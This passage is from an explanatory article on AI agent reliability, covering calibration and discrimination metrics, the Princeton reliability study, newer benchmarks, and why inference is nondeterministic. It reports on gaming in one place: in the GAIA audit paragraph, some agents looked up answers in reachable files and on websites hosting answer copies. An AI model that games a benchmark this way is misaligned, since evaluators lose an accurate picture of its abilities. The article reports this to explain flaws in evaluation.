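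The function has to be strictly increasing. Histogram binning, a common method, replaces all the confidences in a bin with the bin's success rate. If both of the overconfident model's values fell into one bin, they would become 0.6, and the model would be the same as the flat one, with an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5. Rabanser and Papernot advise against histogram binning for selective classification because it destroys the order within each bin.

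Temperature scaling can also change how answers to different questions rank by confidence when it acts on the probabilities of several options. Suppose a model gives two options 55% and 45% on one question, and three options 60%, 20% and 20% on another. It is more confident in its answer to the second question. A temperature of 2 lowers the top probabilities to about 53% and 46%, so the model becomes more confident in its answer to the first.

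Such changes tend to be small. Rabanser and Papernot tested image classifiers on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, and found that temperature scaling consistently improved ECE but left the selective classification gap largely unchanged. Averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks reduced the gap most, because it changed the ranking. Their main experiments used images, so these effects may differ in size for language models, but the argument about ranking applies to any model.

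### Improvement without discrimination

A model can improve its ECE and Brier score just by learning its average success rate. If a model is right 60% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.95, its ECE is 0.35 and its Brier score is 0.363. If training teaches it to give 0.6 instead, its ECE falls to 0 and its Brier score to 0.24, but its AUROC stays at 0.5 because every answer still gets the same confidence.

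ECE can improve without any change in confidence. If the model kept writing 0.95 while its accuracy rose from 60% to 90%, its ECE would fall from 0.35 to 0.05. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, warn that this can happen during reinforcement learning. They found an example when they trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, with GRPO and tested it on five sets of mathematics problems. Average accuracy rose from 46% to 57%, and the ECE of its stated confidence improved from 0.435 to 0.372. But AUROC fell from 0.609 to 0.532, so the model's confidence was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

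### Hard questions and wrong answers

AUROC can also be misleading when the tester pools answers to easy and hard questions. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, give an example with two questions and ten answers to each. Nine answers to the first question are correct, and all ten get a score of 1. Only one answer to the second is correct, and all ten get a score of 0. The AUROC is 0.9 for all twenty answers but 0.5 for each question separately, because the score distinguishes the easy question from the hard one but not correct from incorrect answers to the same question.

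A model can be perfectly calibrated and still be unable to tell its right answers to a question from its wrong ones. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that gets easy questions right 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time, and gives exactly those confidences. Its ECE would be zero, and its pooled AUROC would be 0.95 with equal numbers of easy and hard questions, so neither measure would reveal the problem.

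Zhou and colleagues measure how well a model distinguishes correct from incorrect answers to the same question by calculating AUROC for each question and averaging the results. This excludes questions with only correct or only incorrect answers, because they have no pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer to compare. Taubenfeld and colleagues instead add up these pairs across all questions, which gives more weight to questions with a more even mix of correct and incorrect answers.

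Pooling runs from different tasks hides how well an agent can tell its successful attempts at a task from its failed ones, because very few of the pairs compared come from the same task. In a test with 26 tasks and five runs of each, each run shares its task with only 4 of the other 129 runs, or about 3%. An agent could therefore become much better at recognising its failed attempts without much change in pooled AUROC.

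Taubenfeld and colleagues compared four ways of getting confidence from nine models on four sets of reasoning questions. Asking a model to rate its answer as 0 or 1 gave the lowest ECE after temperature scaling, 0.005, but this method favoured a right answer over a wrong answer to the same question only 52% of the time. The best method on that comparison, at 62%, used the probability the model assigned to "1" when asked for the same rating, but its ECE was higher, at 0.030.

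Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern in five models, using four measures of certainty based on token probabilities. In every combination of model and measure, certainty was a better guide to which questions the model tended to get right than to which answers to a single question were correct. Averaging may explain some of this difference, because they judged each question by its mean certainty over many answers, which is less noisy than the certainty of one answer.

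Ma and colleagues' results suggest how far recognising hard questions can raise AUROC. They trained one version of their model to match its confidence to its average success rate over eight attempts at a question, and another to match its confidence to the result of each individual attempt. The first version's training target didn't distinguish failed attempts from successful ones. Yet this version had the higher AUROC on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, at 0.836 against 0.723. Both figures were apparently calculated over all the questions together. The competition has only 30 problems, so the exact difference means little.

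Which AUROC matters depends on the decision and on how consistent the agent is. An operator choosing which requests to send to staff benefits from recognising hard requests, while one choosing among five attempts at the same request needs to tell the correct attempts from the incorrect ones. Agent A always solves the same six tasks and fails the other four, so its confidence only needs to identify those four. For agent B, all tasks are equally hard, so useful confidence has to separate correct from incorrect attempts at the same task.

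Rewarding stable confidence can work against discrimination between correct and incorrect answers. Princeton's page includes a score for how little an agent's confidence varies across runs of the same task, but excludes it from the overall consistency result. An agent that gave 0.95 confidence to three successful attempts and 0.30 to two failed ones would score only about 0.6, while an agent that gave all five the same confidence would score 1.

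### Ties and rare failures

Models often repeat the same few confidence values, so how ties are counted can greatly affect AUROC. The formula in Rabanser and colleagues' paper counts only pairs where the successful attempt has strictly higher confidence, so ties get no credit. Princeton's page gives them the usual half credit. Under the paper's formula, the flat model's AUROC would be 0 instead of 0.5, the same as that of a model that was always more confident in its wrong answers.

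The difference can also make a model's useful confidence scores look worse than chance. Suppose a model assigns a confidence of 0.95 to five of its six right answers and two of its four wrong ones, and 0.80 to the rest. The right answer has higher confidence in 10 of the 24 pairs, and 12 pairs are ties. The usual AUROC counts each tie as half and gives 0.67, while the printed formula counts ties as zero and gives 0.42. Anyone comparing published scores should check which formula the software used.

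AUROC is also noisy when an agent rarely fails. With a single failure, it depends entirely on where that one attempt falls in the ranking, and with no failures it is undefined. If confidence carries no information and there are no ties, the standard error of AUROC is

√[(s + f + 1) / (12 × s × f)]

where s is the number of successes and f the number of failures. For six successes and four failures, this is about 0.20. With 130 attempts, it is 0.05 if half of them fail but 0.085 if only 13 do. In the second case, an agent with useless confidence could easily score anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. The formula assumes independent attempts, so the real uncertainty is usually larger when the 130 attempts are five runs of 26 tasks.

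## Have consistency and discrimination improved as models became more capable?

Consistency and discrimination have both improved somewhat, but neither as clearly as accuracy. Calibration has improved more than discrimination, partly because accuracy has risen to match the confidence that models already expressed. Most of the evidence comes from the Princeton study. Two benchmarks from November 2026 cover newer models, but they measure repeated success, not discrimination.

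### The Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The oldest include GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, and the newest include GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. (GPT-5.2 counts as two of the 15, because they ran it in two settings.)

Rabanser and colleagues tested each model on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions for a general assistant, at three levels of difficulty, that require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. The other set was the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that remained after the audit of its answer key. The researchers ran every task five times and asked the model after each attempt to rate its confidence that it had succeeded. In further runs they reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random and changed the format of the data.

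Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months. The overall reliability score, an equally weighted average of consistency, predictability and robustness, rose only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's more structured tasks make consistent behaviour easier, but say other differences between the benchmarks may be responsible. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors, according to the study's website, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*.

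### Accuracy and consistency

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that outcome consistency remains low across all models. However, on the tracker's leaderboard, which gives each agent one score per measure across both benchmarks, outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87. The four most accurate agents, which succeed on 75% to 80% of attempts, are also the most consistent (0.81 to 0.87). Among the other eleven agents, consistency doesn't rise with accuracy.

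The table ranks the 15 agents by accuracy and averages their leaderboard scores in groups of five. Calibration here is 1 minus the expected calibration error, so higher is better.

| | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Calibration | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five least accurate | 33% | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Middle five | 56% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Five most accurate | 77% | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.67 |

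The dip in the middle comes partly from the measure, which scores repeated failure as highly as repeated success. The least accurate agent succeeds on only 17% of attempts but scores 0.80, almost the same as the 0.81 of an agent that succeeds on 79%.

A user may care more about how often an agent that has succeeded at a task will succeed again, and the leaderboard allows a rough estimate. With the correction for five runs described earlier, the weakest agent's 0.80 becomes 0.75. This means two of its runs on the same task end differently (1 − 0.75)/2, or 12.5%, of the time. The success comes first in half of those cases, or about 6% of all pairs of runs. Since only 17% of first runs succeed, the agent would fail more than a third of the time when it repeated a task it had just completed successfully.

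By the same calculation, the agent with the highest outcome consistency (0.87, at 79% accuracy) would fail the second time on only about 5% of the tasks where it first succeeded. Capable agents have therefore become much better at repeating a success, although some of this improvement comes from higher accuracy, since an agent that succeeds more often on average will also succeed more often the second time. Whether losing one success in twenty counts as low consistency depends largely on whether a person reviews the agent's work.

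Rabanser and colleagues also found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, even though calibration and robustness generally improved with size. They suggest that larger models have more ways of solving a task, so their runs diverge more. Another possible explanation is that small models fail the same tasks every time, which would also make their outcomes consistent. Comparing large and small models of equal accuracy would help separate the two explanations.

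The agents' actions varied too. All 15 were more consistent in the types of action they took (0.77 to 0.90) than in the order of those actions (0.58 to 0.78). Costs also varied from run to run, especially on GAIA, and became less predictable on its harder questions, where Gemini and many Claude models took many more actions. Outcome consistency usually rose or fell steadily as difficulty increased, depending on the model. Rabanser and colleagues note that one might expect outcomes to vary most at medium difficulty, where an agent is neither sure to succeed nor sure to fail.

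When the instructions were reworded, agents kept between 76% and 96% of their original accuracy, and the newest models generally did a little better than older ones. But the agent that kept 96% also had the lowest outcome consistency, 0.55. Its average accuracy barely changed with the rewording, but its results on individual tasks varied more than any other agent's across repeated runs with the same wording.

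### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, with Claude models among the best on both τ-bench and GAIA. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench, but it did not improve noticeably on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

The most accurate agents on the leaderboard are worse at recognising their own failures than some less accurate agents. The two highest AUROCs, 0.75 and 0.74, belong to agents with accuracies of 75% and 71%. The three agents with accuracies of 79% or 80% have AUROCs of 0.66, 0.65 and 0.54.

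The last of these is the most accurate agent in the study, with an accuracy of 80%, a calibration of 0.80 and a Brier score of 0.81 (subtracted from 1 so that higher is better). An equally accurate agent that always reported complete certainty would score 0.80 on calibration, 0.80 on the same Brier measure and 0.50 on AUROC, with ties counted as half. The best agent's confidence was therefore almost useless for finding its errors, even though its calibration was far better than the weak agents'.

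A similar calculation casts doubt on how much the models have improved at judging their own limits. If an agent is overconfident at every level of confidence, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. That sum is 0.17 + 0.64, or 0.81, for the least accurate agent and 0.75 + 0.07, or 0.82, for the best calibrated one. The two may have been about equally confident, with the second better calibrated because it succeeded much more often. The sum is only an upper limit on average confidence, because an agent may be underconfident on some answers. But it is highest for the three most accurate agents, at 0.94 to 1.00, so these figures provide no evidence that confidence fell as agents improved.

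Rabanser and colleagues take the improvement in calibration as a sign that developers may have trained for it, though they can't confirm this because developers keep their training methods private. Rising accuracy alone could explain much of the improvement, at least in the combined scores, but not all of it. If the best calibrated agent had given every answer a confidence of 0.82, its AUROC would have been 0.50 and its Brier result about 0.81. It actually scored 0.75 and 0.84, so its confidence carried some information about which attempts had failed.

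### Limits of the comparison

Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero where they could but left reasoning models at their providers' default settings. If those defaults make sampling more random, reasoning models will look less consistent than they would under equal conditions. This could hide some progress, since many of the newer models are reasoning models. Rabanser and colleagues did find reasoning models more reliable overall, though these models' reliability had improved less than their accuracy. Results at the default settings do reflect what operators would experience if they can't change the temperature. Rabanser and colleagues raise a different concern, that a temperature of zero may overstate the reliability of agents that need a higher temperature to reach their best accuracy.

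The τ-bench results for discrimination are imprecise because they cover only 26 tasks. For a model that succeeds on 80% of attempts, by the formula given earlier, the standard error of an uninformative AUROC is 0.06 if all 130 attempts are independent. If the five runs of each task just repeat one another, there are in effect only 26 attempts and the standard error is 0.14. The corresponding figures for GAIA are 0.03 and 0.06, so the evidence for a lack of progress on GAIA is stronger than the evidence for improvement on τ-bench.

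Princeton University's audit of the GAIA scaffold found three ways for agents to get at the answers. The correct answer was in a file the agent could reach, file paths contained the benchmark's name, and some agents went straight to websites that host copies of the answers. An agent that looks up an answer is likely to be right on every run and justifiably confident, so such leaks could raise accuracy, consistency and AUROC together. The audit also found that a missing software component had made agents fail every task involving an Excel spreadsheet. This lowered their accuracy but made them look more consistent, because they failed those tasks on every run. The team repaired these faults for the final version of the study, so earlier GAIA results need more caution.

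The final version also uses the corrected formula for outcome consistency described earlier. The team reports that the general trend held after they corrected the formula and added newer models.

The headline finding is that reliability improves more slowly than accuracy, but the overall reliability score had less room to rise. Accuracy on the leaderboard runs from 17% to 80%. Robustness, which makes up a third of the reliability score, was already between 0.84 and 0.99, so it could add little to any improvement. A small rise in the overall score is therefore partly due to how Rabanser and colleagues constructed it. The separate scores for consistency and discrimination are better evidence.

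Rabanser and colleagues also used only one scaffold for each benchmark, and they acknowledge that other scaffolds could give different results. Their two benchmarks cover a narrow range of work.

### Repeated success on easy questions

Models that can solve advanced mathematics problems still make mistakes on questions that most people find simple. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests how often this happens with 544 short text and image prompts. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts are grouped into 136 families of four, each containing an original prompt and its close variants.

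Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The best five were correct on 96% to 98% of single attempts. All five scored 100% on family pass@4, which requires a model to succeed at least once. On family pass^4, which requires a model to succeed repeatedly on all the variants, they scored between 80.5% and 92.4%, with an average of 85.8%.

The strict standard appears to require the model to succeed on all four attempts at each of a family's four prompts, 16 attempts in total. If each attempt had an independent 97% chance of success, all 16 would succeed only 61% of the time. The actual scores are much higher, so the errors must be concentrated in a small number of families. This is better for an operator than the same number of errors scattered at random, because a developer can look for what the difficult families have in common.

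The strict measure combines inconsistency between repeats of the same prompt with inconsistency between variants of it. A model that solved three variants every time and failed the fourth every time would give the same result whenever a prompt was repeated, but the family would still fail the strict measure and pass the lenient one. The gap between the two scores therefore reflects how much a model's success varies within a family, but not how much of that variation comes from each source.

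More capable models seem to answer more consistently. Across 12 models of different sizes from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, the lenient scores ranged from 98.5% to 100%, but the strict scores ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. Nearly all of these models could solve nearly every family at least once, and they differed mainly in how reliably they did so.

Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on the benchmark over the preceding six months. Some of that progress may come from how the researchers chose the prompts. In May and June 2026, they tried each candidate prompt four times on each of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and kept it only if at least one model ever got it wrong. The benchmark therefore focuses on those five models' weaknesses, and a newer model with different weaknesses could score better without being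 more dependable overall. For the same reason, the scores don't estimate how often models fail on ordinary easy questions.

Longer reasoning helped the models much more with text and symbols than with images. Kelly and colleagues found that errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so more reasoning may do little to reduce the most common kind of error these models now make.

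### Repeated success on everyday tasks

Agents do much worse when a task involves many files and several steps. *ShellBench* (Ewington-Pitsos, 2026) introduces 100 everyday tasks based on more than 10 million user requests. Each task has a realistic workspace with untidy files and conflicting sources, and the grading covers correctness and safety. It tested 12 models in five scaffolds at three levels of reasoning, in 53,100 attempts.

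GPT-6 Astra had the highest success rate on single attempts, at 62.5%. GPT-6.1 Sol reached 61.4% at about a sixth of the estimated cost. Because the leading models are so close in accuracy, an operator could reasonably choose between them based on consistency.

The testers ran each task three times under identical conditions. According to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, which relays a TechCrunch article, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all three runs in fewer than half of cases. A perfectly consistent agent with the same accuracy would have done so in 62.5%. After a first success, the chance that the next two attempts would also succeed was therefore below 80% (0.5 / 0.625). If the best agent available for these tasks completed a job this week, there would be a more than 20% chance that it would fail at the same job in at least one of the next two weeks.

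The Princeton study used a single scaffold, and ShellBench helps show how much that matters. On average, the scaffold made little difference to success rates, which ranged from 42.9% with Claude Code to 45.2% with OpenClaw. OpenClaw's foundation helped create the benchmark, which is a reason not to read much into its narrow lead. The difference could be large for individual models. UA.News reports that Meta's Muse Wonder Full succeeded on 56% of attempts in a scaffold called Pi but only 38.1% in Claude Code, and that GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 in Pi but lost to it in Claude Code. A ranking of models by consistency could also change with the scaffold, so the Princeton study's broad trend is more reliable than its ordering of particular models.

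### Will greater capability make reliability redundant?

Consistency and discrimination need no separate attention if a model is capable enough never to err, because it will have both. Rabanser and colleagues compare this with fairness, where a classifier that makes no errors can't make more of them for one group of people than for another.

The argument also applies to some extent to imperfect agents, because accuracy limits how inconsistent an agent can be. If an agent's overall accuracy is a, two runs of the same task can have different outcomes at most 2a(1 − a) of the time. This limit is 32% at 80% accuracy, 6% at 97% and 0.2% at 99.9%.

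In one recent cybersecurity test, consistent success came with greater capability. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the UK's AI Security Institute asked models to break into a simulated company network. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all 11 runs that finished and GPT-6.2 Astra on all 12. On outcome consistency alone, the older model would have matched the newer ones, because its runs also all ended the same way. A setup error gave both Astra models more initial access than the institute had intended. Twelve successes also leave some doubt about the true success rate, since an agent that succeeds 78% of the time would have about a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row.

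Rabanser and colleagues also point out that researchers keep designing harder tests as models improve. The November results fit this. The best models answer 96% to 98% of simple prompts correctly, while the leader on ShellBench completes 62.5% of the tasks. If people keep giving agents harder work as the agents improve, accuracy on that work may stay well below 100% for a long time.

At these levels, equally accurate agents can still differ widely in consistency. For an agent with 79% accuracy, the share of paired runs with different outcomes could be anywhere from zero to 33%. For the Princeton agent with that accuracy and the highest outcome consistency, it was about 8%, or about a quarter of the maximum.

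The objection is even weaker for discrimination. Higher accuracy leaves fewer errors but doesn't by itself help anyone find them. If an airline's agent decides 1,000 refund requests with 97% accuracy, 30 decisions will be wrong. If the agent's confidence is no better than chance at separating right decisions from wrong ones, employees who review the 500 least confident decisions will find only about 15 of the errors.

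### Time horizons

METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, fits a curve to a model's success rate on tasks of different lengths, measured by how long a skilled person takes to do them. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time, and its 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the curve predicts it will succeed 80% of the time. These horizons can look like a measure of consistency, because a wide gap between them might seem to mean that the model is erratic.

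The gap actually depends on how quickly average success falls as tasks get longer. If h is the 50% horizon, a curve of this kind gives the chance of success on a task of length t as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b sets how steeply success falls. The 50% horizon is then 4^(1/b) times as long as the 80% horizon. With b equal to 1, a model with a 50% horizon of one hour has an 80% horizon of 15 minutes.

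Two different agents could produce that curve. One has a 50% chance of solving each one-hour task and an 80% chance of solving each 15-minute task. The other always solves the same 50% of the one-hour tasks and the same 80% of the 15-minute tasks, and always fails the rest. Both have the same horizon, but on the one-hour tasks the first agent's outcome consistency is 0 and the second's is 1.

The curve averages over tasks, so it can't separate luck from differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length. Telling them apart requires running each task repeatedly, as Khanal and colleagues did.

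## Why does a model answer the same question differently?

The most familiar cause is random sampling at temperatures above zero. An operator who controls the server can remove this variation by setting the temperature to zero or by fixing the seed, the starting value for generating the random numbers used to pick tokens. The answers may still differ, because the token probabilities can change slightly from run to run.

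### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store a model's numbers with limited precision and round as they add. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4:

(1,230 + 4) + 4 = 1,230

1,230 + (4 + 4) = 1,240

In the first line, 1,234 rounds down to 1,230, and the same happens when the computer adds the second 4. In the second line, the two 4s make 8, and 1,238 rounds up to 1,240. Exact addition gives the same result however the numbers are grouped, a property called associativity, but with rounding the grouping can change the result.

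Three digits is close to real practice. BF16, a common number format for running language models, keeps between two and three. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, September 2025) got 102 different totals by adding the same eight numbers in different orders, even at the much higher precision of an ordinary Python program.

### Server load

Repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the type of chip that runs most language models, gives the same result every time. A GPU has many cores working at once, and they finish in an unpredictable order, but the software for running language models rarely lets them add to a shared total in that order. Thinking Machines Lab therefore argues that the cores' unpredictable timing, though a common explanation, is not the main reason the order of addition varies.

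The order of additions changes with the number of requests the server is handling. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batches are larger when it is busy. Kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the GPU, divide up their sums differently for different batch sizes.

*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how server load can change a result. In its example, a request requires the sum of four numbers, a, b, c and d, on two cores. If the request is alone, the kernel splits the sum to keep both cores busy and calculates (a + b) + (c + d). If there are four requests, each core can take whole requests, and the kernel adds each request's numbers in order, as ((a + b) + c) + d. If each addition is rounded to three significant digits, 1,230, 4, 4 and 4 add up to 1,240 on the quiet server and 1,230 on the busy one. The customer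 cannot tell which total the server used.

Outputs can also vary for reasons other than batch size. Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) found in *BlockLock* that one default component on Nvidia's H100 GPU gave different outputs for the same prompt even when the server processed that prompt alone. After they disabled the component, repeated runs matched exactly.

### One changed token

A rounding difference affects the text only if two tokens are nearly tied. In one of Qi and colleagues' tests, a token's raw score changed from 24.625 to 24.5 at the 280th step, which is the smallest change BF16 can represent at that size. This put another token first, and the text diverged from there.

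The airline agent might be almost equally likely to check the fare rules or the customer's membership first. If it starts with the fare rules, it may find that the ticket is non-refundable and stop. If it starts with the membership, it may find an exemption and approve the refund. Every later token depends on that first choice, so the runs stay different unless the agent happens to reach the same conclusion in both.

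A longer answer is more likely to change because it has more tokens that could change. If each token had a 0.1% chance of changing, a 50-token answer would have a 5% chance of at least one change, and a 500-token answer would have a 39% chance.

Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different completions, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When the lab used kernels that always add numbers in the same order, all 1,000 completions were identical.

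Most such differences don't change the final answer. In Qi and colleagues' tests of ordinary batching, a request run twice, batched with different requests each time, produced identical text only 53% of the time. But among 188 requests that required a function call, the call changed in only two. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *Detent* that changing the server's load changed the answer to 33 of the 1,319 problems in GSM8K, or 2.5%. An agent that makes dozens of decisions in a row could be affected more often than these single questions suggest.

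### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model contains many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Routing can magnify a rounding difference. If the router gives two experts nearly equal scores, a tiny change in those scores can send the token to a different expert, which does a different calculation.

Some designs also limit how many tokens an expert can accept at once. Qi and colleagues warn that other users' requests can then affect which tokens an expert drops from a given request. Fixing the order of addition wouldn't solve this, because the output would depend on the other requests even in exact arithmetic.

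Routing doesn't have to make a model inconsistent, though. Qwen3-235B is a mixture-of-experts model, and its 1,000 completions matched once the arithmetic was stable.

### Tools, web pages and wording

An agent may also receive different information on each run. Rabanser and colleagues tested tool failures, such as timeouts and garbled data, and format changes, such as renamed parameters and reordered fields. If a booking lookup times out, one agent will try again and another will give up. A web page may also have changed since the last run, in which case a different answer could be correct.

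Rewording a request has a larger effect than rounding because the model starts from different tokens, which can shift the probabilities by any amount. Rounding matters only when two tokens are almost equally likely. Developers can make a model less sensitive to wording through training, but not by changing the server's arithmetic.

### Batch-invariant kernels

A batch-invariant kernel always adds a request's numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab had to rewrite three operations: normalisation (which keeps numbers within a manageable range), matrix multiplication, and attention (in which the model combines information from earlier tokens).

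Attention was the hardest operation to make batch-invariant. When the kernel splits 1,000 earlier tokens across four cores, it normally gives each core 250. On a busier server it might use two cores and give each 500, which changes the grouping. The batch-invariant version fixes the size of each piece instead of the number of pieces, so 1,000 tokens always become three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

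The fixed order slows the model down because the kernel can no longer use the fastest method for each batch. Generating 1,000 short answers with Qwen3-8B took 26 seconds in the standard version of vLLM, a popular program for serving models. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and an improved one took 42.

By late 2026, the two main open-source engines, vLLM and SGLang, both offered a deterministic mode. vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance* (November 2026) still describes its version as a beta. The mode supports Nvidia, AMD and Intel GPUs, and developers have tested it on many models, including mixture-of-experts models. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) introduced SGLang's version and recommends it mainly for debugging and reproducing results.

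Estimates of the slowdown vary widely:

| System | Measured by | Time compared with normal mode |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, first demonstration | Thinking Machines Lab | 1.6 times |
| SGLang deterministic mode | LMSYS | 1.34 times on average |
| SGLang deterministic mode | Xin and colleagues | 1.59 to 6.34 times |
| vLLM batch-invariant mode | Xin and colleagues | 2.83 to 10.3 times |
| vLLM batch-invariant mode | Qi and colleagues | 2.2 to 2.5 times |
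| Detent | Xin and colleagues | 1.04 to 1.17 times |
| BlockLock-Rows, in vLLM | Qi and colleagues | 1.05 to 1.07 times |

The figures come from different models, GPUs and workloads, and Xin and colleagues measured time per output token while the others measured total time. The highest estimates for the existing modes come from researchers presenting a faster alternative, who had a reason to choose conditions where those modes do badly. LMSYS had the opposite incentive, but an operator should expect a noticeable slowdown either way.

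Detent and BlockLock are faster alternatives that avoid slow kernels. Detent keeps fast kernels that are already batch-invariant and fixes in advance the settings that the engine would otherwise choose based on the batch. BlockLock pads requests so that the kernels always process batches of the same shape. Both are research systems, and if an operator changes the GPU or the configuration, new outputs may not match old ones.

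The existing modes also have gaps. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions of each engine's mode by comparing the model's raw scores bit by bit. With Llama-3.1-8B, three of the four versions matched in every comparison. With Gemma3-4B, none did, but vLLM's list of tested models includes only Gemma 2, not Gemma 3. A mismatch in the scores doesn't necessarily change the text, but an operator who needs exact repeatability should test the particular model and settings.

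*LLM-42* (2026) suggests that deterministic inference may have remained largely confined to debugging and verification because it is slow. In its test, a single request that needed determinism forced the whole batch onto slower kernels and cut throughput by 56%.

Developers also want reproducible arithmetic for reinforcement learning. One program usually generates the rollouts and another updates the weights, and rounding differences make the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens. Thinking Machines Lab found that this mismatch made a training run collapse, but that the run stayed stable with either identical arithmetic or a standard statistical correction. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek reports that it built batch-invariant kernels for both training and inference, with what it considers minimal loss of speed.

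### One fixed draw

Deterministic inference makes a model repeat its answer but doesn't make that answer more likely to be right. Suppose the airline agent decides a certain request correctly 60% of the time, and the operator fixes the seed on a deterministic server. Every customer who sends that exact request now gets the same single draw from the model's distribution, so there is a 40% chance that all of them get the wrong decision.

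The effect on the measures can be dramatic. Agent B would on average solve six of its ten tasks every time and fail the other four every time. Its outcome consistency would rise from 0.04 to 1, and its expected pass^5 from 0.078 to 0.60. Both scores would then match agent A's, even though B's accuracy had not improved. (At temperature zero, the fixed answer may be right more or less often than a random draw.)

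Agent A would still be easier to manage, because it fails on certain tasks however the customer words them, while B's failures would depend on the exact text. A customer who rephrased a refused request would in effect get another 60% chance of approval. Moving to a new GPU or updating the software could also change the result. A tester therefore learns little about how dependable the agent is by repeating the same prompt on a deterministic server, and has to vary the wording or the seed.

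Determinism can also make a confidence score based on agreement misleading. If the operator runs a request five times with one seed, all five answers will agree, even if the model was almost as likely to give a different answer. Using five different seeds avoids this. LMSYS lets users set a seed for each request. The server uses the seed to generate random noise, adds the noise to the tokens' scores and picks the token with the highest result. With different seeds, the five answers can differ, but an engineer can still reproduce any of them exactly.

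The main practical benefit for an agent's operator is that an engineer can replay a failed run. If the agent wrongly denies a refund, for example, the engineer can find the step where it went wrong, provided the tools also return the same results as before.

### Longer reasoning

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, examined whether models become more erratic as they reason for longer or grow larger. They divided a model's error into two parts:

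error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average answer over many runs, and variance is how much its individual answers scatter around that average. The main measure, error-incoherence, is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistakes and 1 if its mistakes are entirely random.

One of the benchmarks was SWE-bench, in which agents fix problems in real software and unit tests check the result. If an agent's code passes a unit test with probability p, the average squared error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the average squared error. It is 0 for Agent A, which always passes or always fails a given test. For Agent B, which passes each test with probability 0.6, it is 0.24 / 0.4, or 0.6.

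They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on SWE-bench, multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, and questions about AI safety, though not every model on every test. They usually collected at least 30 answers per question. For the science and general-knowledge questions, they also changed the worked examples in the prompt from run to run, so some of the variance there comes from sensitivity to the prompt.

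Error-incoherence was higher on questions that took more reasoning. Those questions were also harder, so Hägele and colleagues compared runs of the same question. Runs with more reasoning than the median had substantially higher error-incoherence than shorter runs, but similar accuracy. The same was true of SWE-bench runs with more actions.

This doesn't show that extra reasoning causes the inconsistency. A run may become long because the model has stopped making progress, which is also likely to make its answers erratic. When Hägele and colleagues gave the models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. An operator therefore has little reason to cut the budget to improve consistency, but could treat an unusually long run as a warning sign.

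### Larger models

Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, a smaller share of their errors was random, but on the hardest ones that share stayed the same or rose, a trend Hägele and colleagues describe as noisy. They also trained small models to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function, and found that bias fell much faster than variance as the models grew.

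Error-incoherence can rise while a model becomes more dependable, because it measures only the share of the model's errors that are random. For a single unit test, the formula simplifies to the pass rate. An agent that passes the test 90% of the time has an error-incoherence of 0.9, while one that passes 10% of the time has 0.1, though both have an outcome consistency of 0.64. The measure is therefore a poor guide to whether larger models are more consistent, and higher error-incoherence in larger models wouldn't contradict Rabanser and colleagues' finding that smaller models were often at least as consistent.

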